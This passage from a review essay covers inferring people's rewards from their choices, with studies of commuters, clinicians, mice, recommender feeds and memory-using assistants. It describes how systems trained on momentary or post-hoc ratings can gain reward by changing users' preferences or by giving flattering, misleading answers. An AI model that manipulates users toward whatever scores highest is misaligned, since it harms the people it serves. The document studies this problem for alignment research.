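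When she faces several situations, the observer copies her last action in each, and the extra loss is at most 1 per situation. The guarantee concerns averages, so on any day the copied route may be one of her experiments. An observer who names her most frequent route will also eventually settle on the best one, if one route is strictly best. A single experiment does not mislead that observer, but recovery takes longer if she made many early mistakes.

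The same assumption makes it impossible to learn how much she values each route. Suppose she takes B every morning from the start. She has no regret if B is worth 1 and the others nothing, or if all three routes are worth the same. Any reward function that rates B at least as high as the other routes fits her choices. Any estimate the observer makes will be wrong by a fixed amount under at least one of these possibilities, and seeing her take B on more mornings won't reduce the error. If the options change, for example because the council charges a toll on B, the observer can't predict whether she would still take it.

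An observer can recover the sizes only if the learner keeps making informative mistakes. In their other model, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that each choice is Boltzmann-rational given the learner's current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth fast enough that their average error goes to zero. The observer can then estimate the rewards from the logarithms of the learner's choice frequencies, as for any Boltzmann-rational chooser.

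The error in this estimate comes from chance variation in the commuter's choices and from whatever she had not yet learned when she made them. If her own total error grows like the square root of time, the observer's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so the average error per morning shrinks towards zero. The proven limit is very loose, though. If she has taken A, B and C on 24, 67 and 9 of 100 mornings, the part of the limit that allows for chance alone is about 9.6 (at 95 percent confidence), although her rewards of 1, 2 and 0 differ by at most 2. The typical chance error is far smaller, about 0.3 even for the rarely taken route C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjectured that an observer could also learn to predict such a learner's policy at a similar rate.

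Both models require the learner's errors to fade. The commuter who wrongly believes that B is slow and never checks loses 0.5 every morning, so her average regret doesn't shrink, and copying her would lead the observer to A. The chess players whose blunders still identified them after thousands of games show that practice does not always remove a systematic deviation.

### Clinicians who change their practice

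Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, try to recover how a learner's beliefs changed, as well as what was true in the end. Their main case is the allocation of donated livers, where medical understanding has changed several times over the decades. They give the example of a new guideline that tells clinicians to base a decision on features A and B of a case instead of feature C. If the records show that A gained influence and B didn't, the people who wrote the guideline know that the part about B failed.

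In their model, a clinician sees the features of the patients and the organ and scores each possible allocation by a weighted sum of its features. The right weights are fixed but unknown to the clinician, whose belief about them is a normal distribution. For each decision, the clinician draws one set of weights from that distribution, chooses by the Boltzmann rule as if those weights were correct, observes the outcome, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose a clinician starts out thinking that a feature makes no difference, with a variance of 1, and that outcomes vary by chance with the same variance. If every case with the feature has an outcome of 2, the estimated weight goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.33, then to 1.5, so each case changes the belief less than the one before.

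The observer sees the features and the decisions, but not the clinician's beliefs or judgement of the outcomes. Hüyük and colleagues' first algorithm estimates the true weights and the starting belief, and samples histories of outcomes and beliefs that could explain the decisions. Their second drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that behaviour evolves smoothly. They applied the method to real and simulated liver transplant data. Only simulation can show whether the inferred beliefs are correct, since nobody recorded what real clinicians believed. The model also assumes a single decision-maker, so in the records of a whole profession, a change in who makes the decisions could look like a change in beliefs.

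Hüyük and colleagues assume that the profession's aim stayed the same while its knowledge improved. A change in its priorities could also explain the records. The distinction matters to a system that must decide whether earlier or later behaviour better reflects what somebody wants.

### Rewards that drift

Studies that model the reward itself as changing have mostly used mice, and many draw on the same dataset. To collect it, Rosenberg and colleagues let two groups of ten mice roam a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink from a port at the end of one branch, while the other was not thirsty and had no port.

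If the reward could take any value at every location and every moment, a trip of 20 one-second steps would need 127 × 20 = 2,540 numbers. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, reduce this by assuming that the reward is a mixture of a few fixed maps:

r(s, t) = w₁(t) · u₁(s) + w₂(t) · u₂(s) + …

Each map u gives a value to every location, and each weight w sets how much that map matters at time t. With two maps, the model uses 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 numbers to describe a 20-step trip. Ashwood and colleagues also assume that each weight equals its value a second earlier plus a small random step, so goals can drift but tend not to jump. They chose the size of the random steps and the number of maps by how well the model predicted trips not used to fit it.

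For the thirsty mice, the method recovered one map that assigned reward to the water port and another that assigned it to the entrance. The port's reward was highest when a mouse entered, and the entrance's reward exceeded it after about six seconds. For the other group, the method recovered a home map and a map that rewarded exploring. The model predicted held-out trips much better than two methods with fixed rewards.

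These results reveal little about how an individual mouse changes. Ashwood and colleagues pooled the trips of all the mice in a group and used a clustering algorithm to select similar ones, leaving 200 trips for the thirsty group and 207 for the other. The selection also excluded roughly the first 25 trips of each animal, when it was still learning the maze. The method needs more than a hundred trips because one decision may reveal nothing about which map is active. It can predict a new trip only because the same schedule recurs from trip to trip, so the mice have a stable policy if the time since entering counts as part of the situation.

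Similarly, if the description of the situation included how thirsty the mouse was, a single fixed reward function could give water a high value when the mouse is thirsty and a low value after it has drunk. A reward function that appears to change is often a fixed one with a variable missing, just as a toothache explains why Hume's obliging man was peevish. Ashwood and colleagues suggest applying their method to the organ allocation records to infer the hidden goals of clinicians and policy-makers. That would explain the decisions by changing goals, whereas Hüyük and colleagues explain them by changing beliefs, and the decisions alone would not show which explanation is right.

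### Goals that switch

Some changes are abrupt. Suppose the commuter is always either an A regular or a B regular, as in the opening section, but each morning there is a 2 percent chance that she has just changed from one to the other. After a long run of As, an observer using this switching model gives B a chance of 0.12. One B raises this to only 0.25, because a slip is still the more likely explanation. A second B raises it to 0.63 and a third to 0.84. The observer who discounts old mornings by 0.7 gives B a chance of 0.32 after one B and only 0.64 after three, so the switching model reacts less to a slip and more to a real change. It can do this because it already contains the two habits and the rate of switching, which the observer would first have to learn.

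*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) models an animal as having a small number of goals, each with its own reward function. The animal acts Boltzmann-rationally towards whichever goal is active, and its chance of switching to another goal depends only on the current one. The algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each goal was active at each moment, given the current reward estimates, and re-estimating each reward function from the moments when its goal was probably active.

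On the same 200 and 207 labyrinth trips, this model predicted held-out behaviour better than the drifting one. It also scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. The best score came with two goals in each group. Zhu and colleagues call these "thirsty" and "tired" for one group and "exploring" and "tired" for the other. They conclude that goals in natural behaviour probably change in steps.

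The comparison doesn't test that question on its own. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method beat the drifting model even when both had just one goal, so part of its advantage comes from the way it solves for rewards. The rewards in Zhu and colleagues' method can also depend on the action, while those in Ashwood and colleagues' depend only on the location, which makes it easier for Zhu and colleagues' method to fit a given policy. The simulated agent in the grid was also designed to switch goals abruptly.

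Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue instead that behaviour changes smoothly and that an animal often does several things at once, so giving each moment a single label is misleading. A mouse that grooms its side, for example, combines grooming with turning. In their model, the value of each action is a weighted sum of shared components whose weights can change gradually. They applied it to mice in a maze, freely moving mice and macaques drawing. The groups may disagree partly because they are describing different things, since a movement such as turning can blend gradually into another while the goal behind it changes suddenly.

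Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing well, the experimenters switched which spout gave water. Here the situation consisted of the mouse's last few choices and their outcomes. A memory of three trials predicted held-out sessions best, and longer memories overfitted. In the model with three goals, the mice chose correctly 86 percent of the time during what the researchers call exploitation, 64 percent when disengaged and 56 percent when exploring, compared with 74 percent overall. Choosing three goals was partly a judgement, because two were about as reasonable by the Bayesian information criterion. This experiment is closer to the commuter's case than the labyrinth is, because the researchers could fit each animal separately.

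### Switches that depend on the past

A mouse that has just drunk water is more likely to look for something else to do, and a model in which the next goal depends only on the current one leaves this out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SWIRL, in which the chance of switching goals also depends on where the animal is, and the reward depends on the last few places it has been.

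Ke and colleagues used the data from the thirsty mice again, but kept 238 sequences of 500 steps each instead of short trips chosen for their similarity. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse gained nothing by staying there. They compared four versions of the model, with and without each kind of dependence. The version with both predicted held-out sequences best, and it recovered three goals: water, home and exploring. While the mouse was exploring, the inferred reward was 0.7 for reaching the port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving it, which fits the 90-second rule. Versions with memories of three and four locations predicted better still.

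Looking one movement further back made the model worse at predicting held-out behaviour in Ke and colleagues' other dataset. This dataset describes mice wandering around an empty arena as 159 sequences of 300 movements, such as sniffing, grooming and running. The researchers suggest two explanations. They had merged repeated movements, which made the time between steps irregular and may have hidden any effect of history, or the next movement may really depend only on the present one. The recordings also included dopamine levels in the mice's brains, which offer a rare check on the inferred rewards that is independent of behaviour. Correlations between dopamine levels and inferred rewards ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across the five inferred goals, so the support is modest.

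The number of combinations grows quickly as a model looks further back. With 127 locations, a memory of two gives 127² = 16,129 combinations, and each further step multiplies the number by 127. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed window with a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the sequence at every step and uses it to weight the goals. The model is abbreviated to PRISM but is unrelated to the dataset of chatbot ratings of that name.

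They first tested the model on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. Each obstacle added one to the counter and made the agent more likely to give up and go home. Their model predicted this agent's behaviour best. It also recovered the value of going home more accurately than a model with a single reward function (error 5.60 against 6.74), but was less accurate on the value of reaching the original destination (2.40 against 2.06).

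On Ke and colleagues' 238 labyrinth sequences, the average log-likelihood of a held-out action was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This means the action the mouse took typically had a predicted probability of 52 percent, compared with 48 percent under SWIRL and 25 percent from guessing among the four possible actions.

The two scores don't measure the same thing, however. SWIRL's score weights the goals at each step using earlier steps. Sheng and colleagues feed their network the mouse's action along with its location, then use the output to score that same action. Suppose one goal always means turning left and another always means turning right. A network given a left turn as input can put all the weight on the first goal and assign that turn a probability of 100 percent, even if it can't predict anything. Penalties on rapid changes of goal limit this effect in the labyrinth but don't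 remove it. Their score therefore measures how well the model describes behaviour afterwards, and Sheng and colleagues say that it can't yet monitor goals in real time.

This may also explain why the score kept improving as they added goals.

| Number of goals | Mice in the labyrinth | People steering a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
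| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The figures are average log-likelihoods on held-out data, so higher is better. Sheng and colleagues chose four goals for the robot arm because five or more broke the recordings into pieces too short to interpret. They chose three for the mice because adding more brought smaller gains, the maze offers only two obvious aims (drinking and going home), and Ke and colleagues had also used three.

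The robot data come from BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. This is the only human behaviour in these studies of drifting or switching rewards. The four inferred goals were approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Those are stages of one task, so a person who wants a cup moved will go through all of them without any change in what they value.

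### What a changing reward leaves open

Even a complete record of a person's policy fits many reward functions, and allowing the reward to change makes the set much larger. Under the maximum causal entropy model with a fixed reward, an observer can add a free number for each situation, as with the commuter's walk and her coffee. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, set out the equivalent result for a reward that can differ at every step. A reward function produces the observed policy if, for some function v that gives a number to each situation at each time,

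r(s, a, t) = log π(a | s, t) + v(s, t) − γ · (expected value of v in the next situation at time t + 1),

with v set to zero after the last step. In their simulated grid of 25 cells and 50 steps, v contains 1,250 free numbers, compared with 25 if there is one for each cell. Every policy that gives each action some chance fits infinitely many changing rewards, however erratic it is. The simplest is to set v to zero throughout, which makes the reward the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities at each moment. On this account, a commuter who changes route every day also changes what she values every day.

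Shehab and colleagues choose whichever of these reward functions changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending an interval until no single reward function can explain everything in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible switches. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't be used to tell a reward from its opposite, but Shehab and colleagues use it in a more limited way, because the decision rule is already fixed.

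When given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches in each of ten simulated cases, but it needed an enormous amount of data when it had to estimate the policy from recorded behaviour.

| Simulated trajectories | Switches found, out of 5 | Agreement with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
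| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Agreement is 1 when the intervals match perfectly and about 0 when they are random. With less data, the algorithm found too few switches. Sampling errors widen the range of policies that fit the data, so a simpler history of rewards is enough to explain the data.

No one could record 200,000 mornings from one commuter, but Ashwood and colleagues managed with about 200 trips because their assumptions of slow drift and a few shared maps made up for much of the missing data. The same assumptions can also make predictions worse. Shehab and colleagues inferred rewards in an open grid and tested them in two altered ones. In the grid with added barriers, the drifting model predicted behaviour worse than a single fixed reward (−1.35 against −1.32), but in the other it did better (−1.28 against −1.33). Shehab and colleagues' own method, for rewards built from a few unknown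 maps, came closest to the true policy in both grids, at −1.25 and −1.24.

### How much change to allow

A model whose reward can change at every step can fit any record perfectly. For the commuter's twenty As and three Bs, the reward can favour A on each of the first twenty mornings and B on each of the last three, which gives every choice a probability of 1. But because the model assumes no link between one day's reward and the next, it predicts a 50 percent chance of each route the next morning, the same as before she had made any choices.

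The difference appears when the observer has to forecast each morning's choice before seeing it. The table gives the average cross-entropy for four observers, where lower is better. In the left-hand record, she takes A twenty times and then B three times. In the right-hand record, she also makes 23 choices but takes B only on the eighth and sixteenth mornings.

| Observer | A habit that changes | A habit with two slips |
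|---|---|---|
| Counts every morning equally | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Discounts older mornings by 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Allows for a switch between two known habits | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Allows a new policy every morning | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The observer who counts every morning does badly when the habit changes. When the habit stays the same, the observer who discounts does slightly worse than the one who counts every morning. The switching observer does reasonably well on both records, but has the advantage of knowing in advance what the two habits look like. The fully flexible observer does worst on both, despite explaining each perfectly afterwards.

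Researchers who fit changing rewards therefore have to decide how much change to allow, by setting the size of a random step, the number of goals, a penalty on switching or the length of a memory. A good way to choose these settings is to test how well the model predicts actions that were not used to fit it. In studies of people, one individual may supply too few choices to do this at all. Taking the settings from a group, as the mouse studies mostly do, assumes that everyone changes at about the same rate.

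Sometimes describing the situation more fully works better than discounting old evidence. Suppose the three mornings on B happened because workmen had closed route A. When A reopens, an observer who discounts old mornings gives it a probability of only 0.36, because most of the evidence from the first twenty mornings has been discounted. An observer who noted the closure and counts open and closed mornings separately gives A a probability of 0.99.

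## Systems that act on a person's history

If a forecaster predicts that the commuter will take route A and she takes B, the only consequence is a less accurate forecast. A navigation app that predicts A and therefore shows her only A may make her late. It also alters her record, because the next entry will be another A. Whether her past predicts her choice is a separate question from whether it should determine what the app does. If she takes A because she wrongly believes that B is slow, the app can confidently predict A and still help her most by telling her that B takes 20 minutes.

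### A reward function that the system can change

The models of drifting rewards in the previous section let a person's reward change with time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the system that serves the person change it. Their model adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers whatever affects how the person would judge the system's actions, including tastes, beliefs and moods. The reward for the system's action a in situation s is R(s, a, θ), and the probabilities for the next step cover the state of mind as well as the situation:

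p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

In their main example, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores each step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories, and he would apply those scores even to a future in which he had become a believer. The converted Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to being shown more.

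The two versions of Bob want opposite things, so the total reward over ten steps depends on which version's scores the system adds up.

| Whose scores count | Always do nothing | Always show the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the start, if ordinary | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the start, if already converted | −1,000 | 1,000 |

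In the first row, the system loses 100 by converting Bob and then gains 100 at each of the nine remaining steps. After two steps its total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing, but from the third step onwards converting Bob gives a higher total.

Standard training methods add up rewards as if there were only one reward function, so the way developers collect their data determines which row applies. The first row applies to a recommender trained on clicks, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings given after the rater has read the answer is closer to the second row, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such training can produce flattery and persuasive but misleading answers. The last two rows apply when developers learn a reward function once and then train a system on it for a long time.

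A system that optimises the starting reward function gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it can lock them into their starting state. If Bob is already converted when the developers learn his reward function, the best policy keeps him converted and would convert him again if he recovered by chance. Relearning his rewards each month might not help, because a Bob who is still converted would ask for the same thing. Optimising the starting reward function can also push people away from their starting state. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, although he would then rate every step at −10.

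A person can also change through ordinary habit. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of Overcooked in which the player enjoys a job more after doing it. If she at first enjoys only carrying plates, carrying one onion moves her halfway towards preferring onions, and a second takes her three quarters of the way. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who likes onions collects more reward. A robot trained on her enjoyment at each moment could therefore get more reward by blocking the plates until she carried onions instead, while one trained on her original tastes could get more by stopping her from ever carrying an onion.

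These are constructed cases, and the result depends on the numbers. If the converted Bob gave each showing only 5, converting him would not increase the total reward over ten steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general condition for a person who can change once and not change back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that adds up momentary rewards over a long enough period will always do best by causing the change.

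We can conclude from the scores of 800 and 100 that the converted Bob is happier only if a given score means the same thing for different versions of Bob. The way developers learn rewards doesn't guarantee this, and each version would have a reason to exaggerate if he knew how the system used his scores.

### Which version of the person should decide

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One evaluates the system using the reward functions the person would have had if the system had done nothing. This allows for natural change, so it avoids some lock-in, but it gives no credit for helping people develop beyond what they would have managed alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or therapist. Another adds up momentary rewards but forbids any policy that changes how the person's reward function would have developed.

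The most cautious objective permits a policy only if every version of the person that could arise would score it at least as high as doing nothing. It then rules out a policy if another permitted policy is better for some version and worse for none. In Bob's case, the only permitted policy is to do nothing. Each of the eight objectives either allows influence that many people would object to in some example, or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

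A second story shows why better mathematics alone won't settle the matter. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once she has exercised, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100, and she endorses nudges even for times when she is tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about inferring rewards, finding that behaviour cannot separate a person's aims from their mistakes without a normative assumption.

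Describing the situation more fully often fixed the forecasts in the previous section, but it does not remove this difficulty. An observer can include Diana's tiredness in the situation and predict perfectly that she will refuse a nudge when tired and welcome one afterwards. The trainer still has to decide whether her preference when tired or her preference when energetic should take priority.

### Fixed preferences over short and long periods

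*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's preferences should not be the target for a general-purpose assistant. Preferences change when people learn, reflect, take up a new way of life or adapt to what is available. Changes that come from learning cause the least trouble. If the commuter stops taking A because she has discovered how long B takes, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were better informed, which was the same before and after the discovery.

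Other changes in preference have no such fixed point. Someone who takes up an art form may come to value things that meant nothing to them before, and neither set of preferences is better informed. People can also come to prefer what an addictive or oppressive environment offers them. Serving only current preferences gives a system a reason to alter them, while adding up past, present and future preferences requires weights that nobody knows how to choose.

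Tan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, much as people expect a professional to follow the standards of a role. On their account, a good assistant stays uncertain about what a person values and doesn't carry a preference over from one part of life to another without good reason. It leaves hard choices to the person, puts lasting values ahead of passing requests when they conflict, and allows those values to change without manipulating them. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but Tan and colleagues treat that as a separate task from learning how to help someone with those preferences, so a person's history can be good evidence of what they prefer without dictating what the assistant does.

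This only moves the difficulty, because people disagree about what a good assistant would do for Diana. Tan and colleagues accept this and say that society would have to work out the standards collectively. They also argue that developers already train towards such standards. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than which answer they would like for themselves.

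They do consider the fixed assumption reasonable when a system deals with a person for a fairly short time and the wider social setting doesn't matter much. Someone buying groceries or planning a trip usually knows how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single reward function can represent those trade-offs. The retests give this view some support, since much of the inconsistency that appears within days looks more like noise than a change of mind.

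Harmful influence can still occur in a short relationship, however. Limiting a system's training to short periods stops it from learning slow forms of influence, and some investments are no longer worthwhile, as with Bob over two steps. But clickbait works immediately and loses people's trust later. A recommender trained to look one step ahead would choose clickbait every time, whereas one that looked further ahead would take the lost trust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The fixed assumption is therefore safest when the task is narrow and an action's effects on the person are small and show up quickly.

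### Impulsive and considered choices

A person can also have conflicting preferences at a single moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest hopes somebody will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would be much less risky.

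"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" models a person scrolling through a feed as a considered self and an impulsive self. The considered self decides whether to open the app. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a chance q that she is still interested. Each item also has a chance p of appealing to impulse, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

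1. Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives her a net value of v − W.
2. After that, impulse keeps her going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to her considered self and still cost W each.
3. The expected value of a visit is therefore (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p), and its expected length is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).
4. If the expected value is negative, she doesn't open the app.

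Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Value of a visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some appeal to impulse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong appeal to impulse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| The most she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

An observer could correctly forecast an average of ten items per visit for both the second and the fifth feed, but the visits are worth 10 to the user in one case and nothing in the other. As long as a visit has any value to her, adding more appeal to impulse makes it longer. A platform that maximises length this way therefore keeps adding appeal to impulse until a visit is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this in general. In the platform's data, engagement rises steadily until she suddenly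 quits.

The platform in this model aims to make its users well off, and it fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference. Some appeal to impulse can be good for a user. If v rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the best feed for her has a p of about 0.55 and visits of about six items. The longest visits, of 14 or 15 items, are again worth nothing to her.

Kleinberg and colleagues define the considered self's preferences as the real ones. Evans and colleagues made the same choice when they sided with the plan for a vegetarian lunch over the doughnut. Anyone who thinks an evening of idle scrolling has its own value will find the table too harsh. But the model does suggest that a user coming back to the app is better evidence of value than how long she stays, because her considered self decides whether to open it.

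### Evidence from recommenders

Researchers can look for such a conflict by asking users about the items a ranking algorithm chose for them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts the site's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the posts and asked whether the person wanted to see more like each one.

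Twitter's algorithm predicted what users would engage with, and the company's own experiments had found that it increased the time they spent on the site. Users said they valued the posts it chose only slightly more than the latest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, and valued its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The posts it chose contained more anger and left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political posts.

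Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what people want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's posts by stated preference, anger, partisanship and hostility fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because the new ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. They had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so a ranking with a larger pool might avoid this. A stated preference is also a judgement made at one moment, by someone who may be tired of the survey.

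A later experiment on the same site tested whether an algorithm changes its users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

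Among people who had used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party did not change detectably. Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

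Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the accounts people follow. In the group that switched to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These follows remain when the algorithm is turned off, so even if the switchers had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

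A recommender can influence which accounts a person follows, and then use those follows to choose what to recommend next. This is similar to an urn in which each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour, making that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the recommender treats the follows as independent evidence of taste, it will count some of its own earlier effects as the person's preferences. The person's record still predicts what they will read next, and may predict it better than before.

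The experiment does not show that the algorithm had learned in training to change people's opinions, or that users regretted the change. The asymmetry may also have another cause, since only 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it deliberately. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics left the results much the same, but the chronological users may differ from the others in ways nobody measured, such as wanting more control.

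Personalised recommendations can also leave people better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus compared with bestseller lists, although the gains were uneven. Consumer surplus is the value of a purchase to the buyer beyond its price. Economists usually estimate it from choices, so it would tend to count an impulse purchase as a gain. Even so, the result is a reason not to discard history altogether, because whoever builds a list without it is still choosing what to show the customer.

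### Assistants that remember

Assistants with memory use a person's history more openly, by putting remembered facts about them into the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two answers written by the same model, which also received nine items from the participant's own history when writing one of them. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use those items, and analysed 821 judgements from 87 people.

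| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The gaps in the first two rows are small enough to be chance, particularly as people repeated only about two thirds of their choices when asked again. The third row is clearer evidence that people dislike an assistant that brings up their history at every opportunity. The result also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, people more often preferred the answer with memory when Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers (48 percent to 37) and when GPT-5.2 did (44 to 35), but more often preferred the one without memory when Gemini 3.1 Pro did (60 to 31).

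For each person, the researchers selected the 15 questions out of 100 for which memory changed the answer most. The percentages therefore don't show how people feel about memory in everyday use. The study also covered only single answers, so it can't show whether people come to value or resent being remembered over months.

Automatic judges choose answers with memory more often than people do. On the comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45 percent of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67 percent of the time, and an existing reward model that could see the memories chose it 81 percent of the time. Training an assistant to satisfy either judge would teach it to use people's histories more than they want.

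People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more headings, whether or not memory had improved them. They also favoured answers with memory when the remembered facts were relevant to the question and supported what the answer assumed about the person. They marked answers down for assuming more than the question justified. Adding these features to ordinary measures of quality raised the accuracy of the researchers' model on strong preferences from 67.0 to 72.8 percent, so how an answer uses a person's history matters separately from how good it is in other respects.

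*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports tests in which more capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant remembered preferences, possibly because they attend more closely to everything in their context. When asked to suggest a present for a cat, one model used its memory that the user liked reunions and lively occasions, and its suggestions drifted towards a party. Those memories might predict well which party the user would enjoy, but they don't help with choosing the present.
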